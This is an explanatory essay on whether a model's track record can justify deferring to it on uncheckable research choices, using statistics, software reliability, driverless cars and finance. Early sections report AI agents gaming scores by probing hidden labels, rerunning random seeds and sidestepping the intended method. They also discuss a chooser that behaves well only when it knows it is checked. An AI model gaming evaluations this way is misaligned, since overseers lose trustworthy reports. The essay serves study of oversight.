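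The two researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier work and closed only 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum and submitting predictions to a server that scored them. People gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

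The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to different data. The top method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. So nobody seems to have tested the 97% method at that scale, and the researchers suspect that they poorly set up the method they did test. Even so, the results support their view that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

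The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the larger model to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden labels. Others trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they tried to close the loopholes, the agents found new ones.

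In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up with better protection against this. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept one more benchmark secret and stored its data where the agents couldn't reach it.

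The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten secret benchmarks. Methods the researchers chose from the top scorers also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over. A record on several different tests is therefore better evidence about performance on a new test than an equally impressive record on one.

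The follow-up also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method won on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a more informative comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. So at least where feedback is quick and automatic, having experienced researchers choose the direction didn't measurably improve the results.

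*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a fuller account of the same work, adds a test on a much more powerful model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the April attempt on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on that audit, so the score probably makes the model look safer than it is, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

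### From checkable to uncheckable research

Anthropic chose the April problem because it had a single objective measure of success, which it says most problems in AI safety lack. Choosing a laboratory's project for the year has no such measure either. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish *crisp* tasks, whose results people can verify, from *fuzzy* ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, including deciding which research directions to pursue.

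A developer could train a model on crisp tasks and hope that its skill carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure whether it does without a way to score the fuzzy task, which the developer lacked to begin with. For the plan to work, performance on the training task has to correlate with performance on the real one, both during training and afterwards, and the model has to keep performing well in use. Further successes on crisp tasks support only the last condition. A model could correctly predict the winner of every benchmark comparison for years without giving a laboratory direct evidence that it can recognise an important problem.

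Joshua Clymer is more optimistic in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*. He accepts that moving from work that people can grade to work that they can't is an "extreme distribution shift". But he thinks graders don't need to know the right answers if they can recognise good ways of looking for them. They could reward agents for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties, on questions where the graders have no strong opinions. Developers could then train agents without data from after 2020 and see whether the agents discover the main results of the following years.

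A laboratory could adapt this test by asking a model trained on research up to 2020 which abandoned methods deserved another try. The results would be much better evidence than another set of benchmark comparisons, but the test would still favour ideas whose value people have since recognised. If the model chose a method that would have worked but that nobody revived, the choice would count as a mistake.

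As a fallback, Clymer argues that agents needn't be perfect, because relying on them is no worse than having people do the research if they work about as earnestly as people do. A commenter replied that an agent could tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, unless developers severely restricted what it knew. Clymer acknowledges that his plan fails if agents only appear to seek the truth.

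The worry applies to any chooser that can tell when conditions have changed. A driver who slows down at every speed camera has a perfect record at speed cameras. Adding ten more cameras wouldn't provide any evidence about how fast she drives elsewhere. Similarly, a track record can be used to estimate

P(good choice | people can check it),

but a laboratory that relies on a model for uncheckable choices needs

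P(good choice | people can't check it).

If the chooser can't tell whether a choice will be checked, its checked and unchecked choices should be about equally good when the choices are similar. If it can tell, their quality may differ by any amount, and a longer record of checked choices won't reveal the difference. This can happen even if the chooser is honest, because it may have learned habits that earn good scores and have nothing to guide it when a choice isn't scored.

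Hidden cameras would help with the driver, and a laboratory could check a random sample of its model's decisions without announcing which ones. This works for routine choices that somebody can eventually evaluate. A decision about a year's compute is harder to disguise as routine, because the model can tell from the size of the budget that it isn't.

### Would reasons or people do better?

Reasons can also stop being good when conditions change, and people can hold on to them for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. An expert's experience is also a record from the past. Superforecasters had an excellent record of predicting world events and still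 underestimated AI progress.

The laboratory's senior researchers have the same problem with the revived training method. They know that several groups tried it years ago and dropped it, but those groups probably worked with much weaker models. In the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that some approaches mostly failed on small models, but they think these might work on more capable ones. The method's past failure may therefore be poor evidence about its chances now. That makes the researchers' low estimate less secure, though it doesn't show that the laboratory's model is right to rank the method first.

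Reasons still have an advantage over a track record alone because they often show which conditions a choice depends on. If a researcher recommends a method because it saves memory, colleagues will know to reconsider it when better chips arrive. An opaque model might favour the method for the same reason without anyone knowing that the chips mattered. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make different mistakes from people, which reviewers may struggle to recognise.

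### Can people detect a shift in time?

Some shifts are easy to see before any results arrive. A foundation can count novel proposals as they come in, and if it has sorted its record by kind, it can work out how much to discount the model's advice. Few shifts are as obvious as the COVID-19 pandemic. Users had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert system during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the change in patients, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*.

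A lack of visible change is weak evidence that conditions have stayed the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against inferring from two similar-looking datasets that no shift has occurred. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows mathematically that when the mix of cases and the frequency of outcomes change together in certain ways, nobody can fully work out what has changed without outcomes from the new setting or further assumptions. Concept shift is at least as difficult to identify, since proposals may look exactly as they did before.

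Once outcomes are available, a large drop in accuracy is fairly easy to detect. If the foundation accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 30 results give it an 80% chance of noticing that a model's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%, though the laboratory would take three decades to produce that many. Noticing a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 420 results.

Medical models often do worse in external validation, when they are tested on data from elsewhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter had a substantial drop of at least 0.1 in AUC. External validation can catch such drops before patients depend on the model.

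More recent evidence from the automated researchers is mixed. The April tests included data from different sources to reveal methods that worked only on the original data. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited accidental patterns still passed because the new data contained the same patterns. In August, a monitoring model read the agents' work and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but says future models might not.

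Chen and colleagues could test their agents' methods on new benchmarks and larger models within days. The laboratory can't test its choice of project for the year that quickly, but it can look through the model's past picks for other abandoned methods. If there are hardly any, the model has little relevant record on the revived method, even if nothing in the field has changed.

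## Can a record of success rule out rare disasters?

A model could have hundreds of past picks of the right kind, made under conditions that haven't changed, and still be dangerous to follow. If one pick in a thousand leads to a disaster, there is a 74% chance that 300 picks will include none. A clean record puts an upper limit on how common disasters can be, but that limit falls slowly as the record grows.

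### The rule of three

Suppose each pick has the same small chance *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that *n* picks all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest disaster rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

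*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean choices, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 1%.

| Disaster rate to rule out | Clean choices needed | Time at 50 projects a year | Time at 200 grants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years | 18 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 years | 15 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 years | 150 years |

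*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that, with a 95% limit, if the true rate were any higher than the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely a low rate was to begin with.

How low the rate has to be depends on what a disaster would cost. In the earlier example of accidents that cost 200 units, following the model gained the laboratory an extra 2.4 units per pick before any accidents. Accidents on more than 1.2% of picks would cancel that gain, and the laboratory would need 250 clean picks to rule that out. In general, if following the model gains *G* per pick and a disaster costs *L*, the record has to reach about

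*n* = 3*L*/*G*.

Ruling out a disaster that does 20,000 units of damage would require 25,000 picks without one. A few hundred choices can show ordinary skill, but the record needed to rule out a disaster grows in proportion to the damage. The formula assumes that the staff's picks never cause disasters, so it is somewhat biased against the model.

### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure people can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. His answer, the *rule of succession*, applies to someone who at first considers every possible rate equally likely, from 0 to 100%. After *n* clean choices, that person should put the chance of a disaster on the next one at

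1/(*n* + 2).

After 300 choices without a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 302 chance, or about 0.33%, that the next choice will cause one. The chance of getting through another 300 without a disaster is only about even.

Before any choices are made, though, the rule puts the chance of disaster at one half, which is absurd for most research. Suppose a second person starts from 1 in 10,000, which in Laplace's formula is equivalent to having already seen 9,998 clean choices. After the same 300 choices, this person's estimate is 1 in 10,300, while the first person's is 34 times as high on the same evidence. The record has barely changed the second person's estimate, and it would take thousands more clean choices to bring the two estimates close together.

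### Testing software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build flight-control systems have had this problem for decades. In the early 1990s the usual requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this was reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But they showed that nobody could confirm it by testing. For an observer with no prior belief about the software, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours after *t* hours without failure is

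*t*/(*t* + *s*).

An even chance of a billion more hours therefore takes a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Engineers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

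Both papers consider shortcuts, but none is sufficient. Engineers can correct each fault as it appears, but the common faults appear first and the rare ones stay hidden. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so the engineers then need another long run without failures. A laboratory that retrained its model after a narrow escape would be in the same position.

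A second, separately written program offers only limited protection, because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the other. A developer's past successes don't rule out a failure either. By Laplace's rule, after ten successful products in a row, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement.

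Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives an input only once a month, but that engineers can test ten times a second, would need just 16 days of testing. A model that chooses research projects seems similar, since a laboratory could quickly show it 30,000 invented proposals, but somebody would have to know which of them would have ended in disaster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made a similar point about software. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and marked the answers correctly. They still considered their original message valid, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show; the limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

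### Adding evidence about design

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for combining a clean record with that other knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can seldom justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that they may be able to defend a more limited claim, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method is applied to every set of prior probabilities that fits this claim, and the least favourable answer is used.

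Suppose the laboratory wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its model's picks will cause a disaster. Before following any of them, its engineers have confidence *θ* that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, perhaps because the model can choose only among projects that involve nothing hazardous. In the least favourable case, the rest of their belief falls on rates just above 1 in 1,000, which are too high to accept but as hard as possible to detect. After *n* clean picks, their confidence that the rate is acceptable is

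*θe*^(−*n*/100,000) / [*θe*^(−*n*/100,000) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*n*/1,000)].

| Confidence before any picks | Clean picks needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 80% | about 1,600 |
| 90% | about 750 |
| 94% | about 200 |

Good evidence about design can therefore make the task manageable, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes for driverless cars. But in the last row, nearly all the confidence was there before the first pick. The design evidence must also support a stronger claim than the laboratory wants to make. If its engineers were 80% confident only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, no number of clean picks would raise the 80%. The least favourable beliefs would then put the rate either just below or just above 1 in 1,000, and both rates would produce much the same record.

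Engineers have little basis for such confidence in an opaque model, since they can't inspect its reasons for signs of carelessness. But they may know a good deal about which projects it can choose and what those projects can do. Confidence can also grow in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits a system's early use and expands it as the system builds up a clean record.

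### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much longer record than any model that chooses research. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Showing that they are 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night.

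Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, and it is about a fortieth of the higher one.

The record is much stronger on injuries, because they are more common. Waymo reports that its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (roughly 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000). For crashes causing serious injury or worse, the reduction was 95% (about 3 crashes instead of 58). Luck can't plausibly explain gaps this wide. These are the company's own figures, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent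 study of about 50 million miles also found a large advantage.

It is reasonable to infer that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, since many deaths and serious injuries have the same causes, such as speeding and drunkenness. Counts of common, smaller harms can therefore be evidence about rarer, worse ones when they share causes. The inference is weaker for a disaster with a different cause, such as the cyberattacks Kalra and Paddock mention. An attack on a whole fleet could happen without any earlier rise in ordinary crashes.

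*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything about a car except how far it has driven. Its author, who has worked on an alternative calculation, points out that nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions, which give some confidence before it goes on the road. This criticism is fair, but the author adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how confident people were at the start.

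Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers covers surface streets, but its worst trouble in 2026 was on freeways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back despite Waymo's corrective steps.

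Driving into a construction zone isn't a crash unless the car hits something, so a car could do it many times without affecting its crash rate. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department treated the incidents as "an imminent hazard to public safety" and didn't wait for someone to die. Near misses like these are more common than disasters and so give an earlier warning, but only if somebody counts them. Three cars made the same mistake, and if they share a fault, their miles are not independent tests, so the rule of three makes the fleet look safer than it is.

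### Steady gains with a hidden cost

The discussion so far has treated the disaster rate as unrelated to the successes. But some strategies produce good results because the chooser is accepting the risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose a fund has a 99% chance each month of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its average monthly return is slightly below zero. Yet it has a 55% chance of going five years without a loss, and during that time it will show a steady return of 12.7% a year. If 100 funds follow this strategy, about 55 will have perfect records after five years. The other 45 will have closed, and investors comparing the remaining funds may never hear of them.

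Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, had a record of this kind. When two very similar bonds had slightly different prices, it bought the cheaper one, sold the other short, and profited when the prices converged. Because each gain was tiny, the fund borrowed until its holdings were worth roughly 25 times its own capital. It returned about 43% after fees in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997.

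In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Frightened investors rushed to buy the safest bonds, and price gaps that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had expected to close grew wider in many markets at once. The fund lost 44% of its value that month and most of the rest in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then organised a rescue in which fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion. Unlike an opaque model, the fund's partners could explain their trades in detail, but this did not protect them. Anyone who knew how much they had borrowed could have seen that a fairly small fall in the value of their holdings would ruin them, but their monthly returns didn't show this.

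Situational Awareness, a fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner that invests in AI companies, came close to a similar collapse in 2026. Its gains had been very large rather than steady, but it too had borrowed heavily. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, a sudden fall in AI-related shares in July led banks to demand more money against its loans. The fund had to sell a large part of its shares to the investment firm Citadel, and it lost 65% in the third quarter.

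It was nevertheless up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, which means that it must have grown more than fivefold in the first six months. The return for the year looks excellent, but someone who joined at the end of June because of those earlier gains would have lost nearly two-thirds of their money and would need a gain of 186% to recover it. Aschenbrenner has since told investors that the fund will accept "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). That is a sensible rule for anyone whose gains compound, because later gains cannot restore a fund that has lost everything.

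### Harms that a research score leaves out

A fund's losses appear in its returns, but a research chooser's score may leave out harm altogether. If a foundation counts discoveries, a project that does serious damage can leave the count unchanged or even raise it. Suppose a virology project discovers which mutations would make an animal virus spread easily between people. The result answers an important question and is widely cited. If someone later uses it to make the virus, or the virus escapes from the laboratory, the project still counts as a success in the foundation's record.

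In AI research, a group might publish a cheap way to give small models a dangerous ability, such as finding weaknesses in power station software. Other groups would adopt the method because it works, so by most measures the project would be very successful. A false assurance of safety is even harder to spot. A laboratory might fund a new safety test and call it a success because every model passes. If the test can't detect a particular kind of deception, it will keep looking successful until somebody relies on one of those models for something important.

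Training a model on project outcomes can make this worse, because the model learns only from the results in its data. If a kind of disaster happens once in 10,000 projects, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 past projects include no example of it. The model would then not learn to avoid projects that risk such a disaster, and if those projects succeed more often than safer ones, it would learn to favour them. Selecting models by their records has a similar effect. A laboratory would probably stop using a model whose pick had caused a disaster, so nearly all the models still in use will have clean records, including some that were just lucky.

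A foundation could keep a more accurate record by asking outsiders to look for accidents, near misses and misuse for several years after each project, just as the Swedish breast cancer trial counted the cancers that screening had missed. But the rule of three would still apply, so 300 well-monitored projects without a disaster could rule out only a disaster rate above 1%.

The personal records of the laboratory's senior researchers have the same limitation as the model's. If the researchers have chosen 20 projects without a disaster, the upper limit on their disaster rate is about 14%, so their records alone don't justify trusting them on this point either. But there is other evidence in their favor. People have watched many thousands of researchers work and know roughly what mistakes they make. The researchers would also be harmed by an accident in their own building, and others can ask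 them what could go wrong. This evidence is weaker for wholly new kinds of research, and it doesn't show that people choose safely, but it gives more reason to start with some confidence in them than in the model.

### Separating wasteful choices from dangerous ones

Most research choices can't cause a disaster. If a foundation follows a model's advice on which medieval manuscripts to study, or which statistical method to develop, the worst likely result is a wasted grant. When the possible loss is no larger than the project's budget, the argument's fourth premise can be true before the model has any record, and an ordinary record of successes and failures is enough to decide whether to follow its advice. Demanding 30,000 clean choices here would mean giving up good research for no gain in safety.

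The foundation can separate these cases from the dangerous ones without knowing why the model expects a project to do well, because the danger lies in the project itself and reviewers can read the proposal. They can ask what materials and equipment the work involves, what could happen if it succeeds, who could use the result, and whether anyone could stop the work or undo the damage. Reviewers should preferably not know how highly the model ranked the proposal, since a high ranking could make them more lenient.

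Testing this kind of review is also much easier than waiting for disasters. Suppose 1% of the projects a model picks could be catastrophic. A foundation could mix 30 proposals it knows to be dangerous with the ordinary ones. If the reviewers caught all 30, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share they miss at about 10%. Then at most about one pick in 1,000 would be a dangerous project that got past them, and the disaster rate would be lower still, because most dangerous projects don't end in disaster. To rule out a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000 from the model's record alone, the foundation would need 3,000 clean picks.

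The test is limited because the foundation can plant only dangers that somebody has already recognised. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice reported that they had instead made a form of mousepox that killed even some vaccinated animals. A reviewer might well have passed the original proposal as pest control. A model that looks for promising but overlooked ideas may also pick more than its share of projects with dangers that nobody has noticed. Review can greatly reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, so there is still a case for separate safeguards. Similarly, the British nuclear industry's guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, never allowed engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had been tested, so a plant that needed more protection had to add other safeguards.

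The revived training method doesn't fit neatly into either group. Running it may only waste a year's compute, which the laboratory could survive. If it works, the laboratory will have a new and possibly dangerous model, but it can decide separately whether to use that model. The chooser's record might justify using the compute, but it would not be evidence that the resulting model was safe to release.

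## What if research takes years to show whether a choice was right?

The laboratory should learn within about a year whether the revived training method works. Someone who chooses projects in medicine or basic science may wait decades for an answer, and some kinds of research never produce a clear one. So someone could choose well for a whole career without building a track record that proves it.

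### How long results take

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, traced new drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014 back to the research behind them. For 102 drugs, they could date when publications about the drug's target, usually the molecule it acts on, began to grow rapidly. The median time from then to approval was 36 years, and clinical trials and regulatory review typically took only about eight. Earlier studies that measured from a single key discovery found delays of 22 and 25 years.

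These figures come only from drugs that succeeded. While a funder is waiting, they can't tell a slow success from a failure. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a study of prominent basic research with clear medical potential, only 25% of which had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. The rest may have included both dead ends and work that needed more time.

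People often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Some timed the path from a publication to a clinical guideline, others from a drug's discovery to its sale. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) adds that the article usually cited for the figure also made its own estimate of 15.6 years from a landmark study until doctors used its findings half the time.

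Delays can also shrink. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) asked what might cut the delay from 17 years to 17 months, and the first vaccines arrived even sooner. But those vaccines relied on decades of earlier work, whose funders still had a long wait.

Scientists can take just as long to notice a useful paper. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for *sleeping beauties*, which attract little notice for years and then many citations. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line in between. If *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line and *m* is the best year, the score is

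*B* = sum, for *t* from 0 to *m*, of (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*).

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper that gets no citations until it is ten years old, and then gets ten, scores 45, which would put it in the top 1%. The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many variables, had one of the highest scores. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Researchers had been using the technique since long before that, often without citing Pearson, so the 101-year delay overstates how long people neglected the idea.

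About 80% of the top sleeping beauties got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Specialists who judged such a paper after ten years would probably have called it a failure, and the evidence from their own field would have supported that judgment.

### Forty scored choices in twelve years

Suppose an institute starts ten projects a year and needs eight years to judge each one. Suppose also that 5% of an ordinary chooser's projects succeed. After twelve years the institute has started 120 projects but can judge only the 40 from the first four years. An ordinary chooser would average two successes among those 40, and a chooser twice as good would average four.

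Luck could easily make the worse chooser look better. An ordinary chooser has a 14% chance of four or more successes, and one twice as good has a 22% chance of two or fewer. The better chooser is only 2.3 times as likely to get exactly four successes, so someone who began with even odds would end up about 70% confident that a record of four came from the better chooser. The test that needed 195 choices to tell a 60% hit rate from guessing would need about 185 here, and the institute would have to wait about 27 years for them.

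Learning who can find the most valuable projects would take even longer. Suppose one success in ten produces nearly all the value. An ordinary chooser picks such a project one time in 200, so there is an 82% chance that the 40 scored projects include none. For a chooser twice as good, the chance is still 67%. The institute would be measuring skill at finding modest successes and hoping that it extends to great ones.

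The chooser with the higher hit rate can even be the one who has produced less value. If a modest success is worth 1 unit and a great one 1,000, a cautious chooser with 20 modest successes in 200 projects has a hit rate of 10% and has produced 20 units. A bolder chooser with one great success in 200 projects has a hit rate of 0.5% but has produced 1,000 units.

The institute's model would also have changed. If the developer replaced it every five months, the institute would be using the 29th version after twelve years. The 40 scored choices would come from the first ten versions, at about four each. Testing the newest version on the old proposals would be unreliable, because its training data might include the results. The institute could keep using the first version until its record was long enough, but by then much better models would be available.

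### Venture capital

Venture capital firms are probably the closest human case. They back young companies, many of which fail, and a few successes provide much of the return. A firm raises funds several years apart, and its investors learn a fund's final return only when the fund is wound up.

In *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, Korteweg and Sørensen (2017) studied how well a firm's past funds predict the performance of its future ones. They divided the variation in returns into lasting differences between firms, conditions shared by a firm's overlapping funds, and everything specific to a single fund, which they treated as noise. In their simplest model of venture capital, lasting differences made up about 3.5% of the variation, shared conditions 10% and noise 87%.

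Private equity firms seem to differ in skill, but the good ones are hard to identify. A firm at the 75th percentile of expected returns should earn about 6.6 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th. If a firm's five past funds put it in the top quarter, there is a 37% chance that its expected future returns are also in the top quarter, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. With 50 past funds the chance would be 53%, but no firm has raised nearly that many. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that investors would need to see at least 25 funds to identify the best firms with reasonable certainty, which would take about 75 years for a firm that raised one every three years.

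Some of the apparent consistency also comes from shared market conditions rather than skill. Two funds that a firm runs at the same time will both do well in a boom, which can make the firm look reliably skilled. Across venture capital and other private equity funds, this overlap explained 44% of the correlation between a firm's successive returns. The institute's eight-year projects would overlap in the same way.

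Some investors still choose funds better than chance. *Measuring Institutional Investors’ Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* found that investors' returns varied more than they would have if the funds had been assigned at random. Korteweg and Sørensen suggest that skilled investors use other information, such as how a firm finds its deals and what incentives its partners have. A laboratory would have less evidence of this kind about an opaque model.

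Venture capital is an imperfect comparison because a firm's returns depend not only on how well it chooses companies but also on how well it advises them and competes for the best ones. A model that ranks an institute's own proposals doesn't have to compete for them, so its record might be more informative than a venture capital firm's, though it would still take many years to build.

### Results that never arrive

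Waiting longer can't reveal what would have happened to projects that nobody ran. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example, a judge must release a defendant on bail for the court to learn whether the defendant would return for a hearing.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the problem while advising a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When the system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had repaid it. But when the system would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

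Suppose an institute's staff fund 20 of 100 proposals, and four succeed. The model would also have chosen 20. Twelve of them were among those the staff funded, and three of the twelve succeeded. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other eight, so the model's hit rate could be anywhere from 15% (3 out of 20) to 55% (11 out of 20). The staff's was 20%. In general,

highest possible hit rate − lowest possible hit rate = share of the model's picks that nobody ran.

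More years of the same kind of data wouldn't narrow this range. The range would be very wide for a model that often found good projects the staff had overlooked, and narrow for one that nearly always agreed with the staff and so had little to offer.

The results of similar funded proposals may be a poor guide to how the eight rejected ones would have done, because the staff may have known things that nobody recorded. For example, they might have turned down a proposal that looked excellent on paper because its author couldn't answer basic questions about it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also discusses the problem of unrecorded information.

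A model trained on such records can learn a laboratory's circumstances as if they were facts about science. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes a laboratory that never used cryo-electron microscopy because it didn't own the microscope. A model trained on its choices might learn that the technique is rarely worth using. Air Street Press recommends that laboratories sometimes also try their second choice, and record all the options and what they expect from each before any results arrive.

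That is good advice for experiments that take a week. But if the institute ran one rejected project a year, it could score only four of them after twelve years. At a 5% success rate, there is an 81% chance that all four would fail, and the institute would then learn almost nothing about the projects it had rejected.

D’Amour discusses another approach, in which people receive an AI system's advice on a random selection of cases and decide the rest without it. This allows a fair comparison of decisions made with and without the advice, even though some outcomes are missing. But it can only put bounds on how well the system would do if it decided alone. An institute could therefore learn that its staff choose better with the model's advice and still not know whether to defer to it.

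### Early signs of success

A funder that can't wait eight years may use a proxy, such as citations in the first few years. These are a reasonable guide to how much attention an ordinary paper will get. Ke and colleagues estimate that for nearly 90% of papers, yearly citations had already peaked and fallen sharply. But early counts are worst at identifying sleeping beauties, papers that get little attention for years and then become widely cited. These include some of the work a funder would most regret rejecting.

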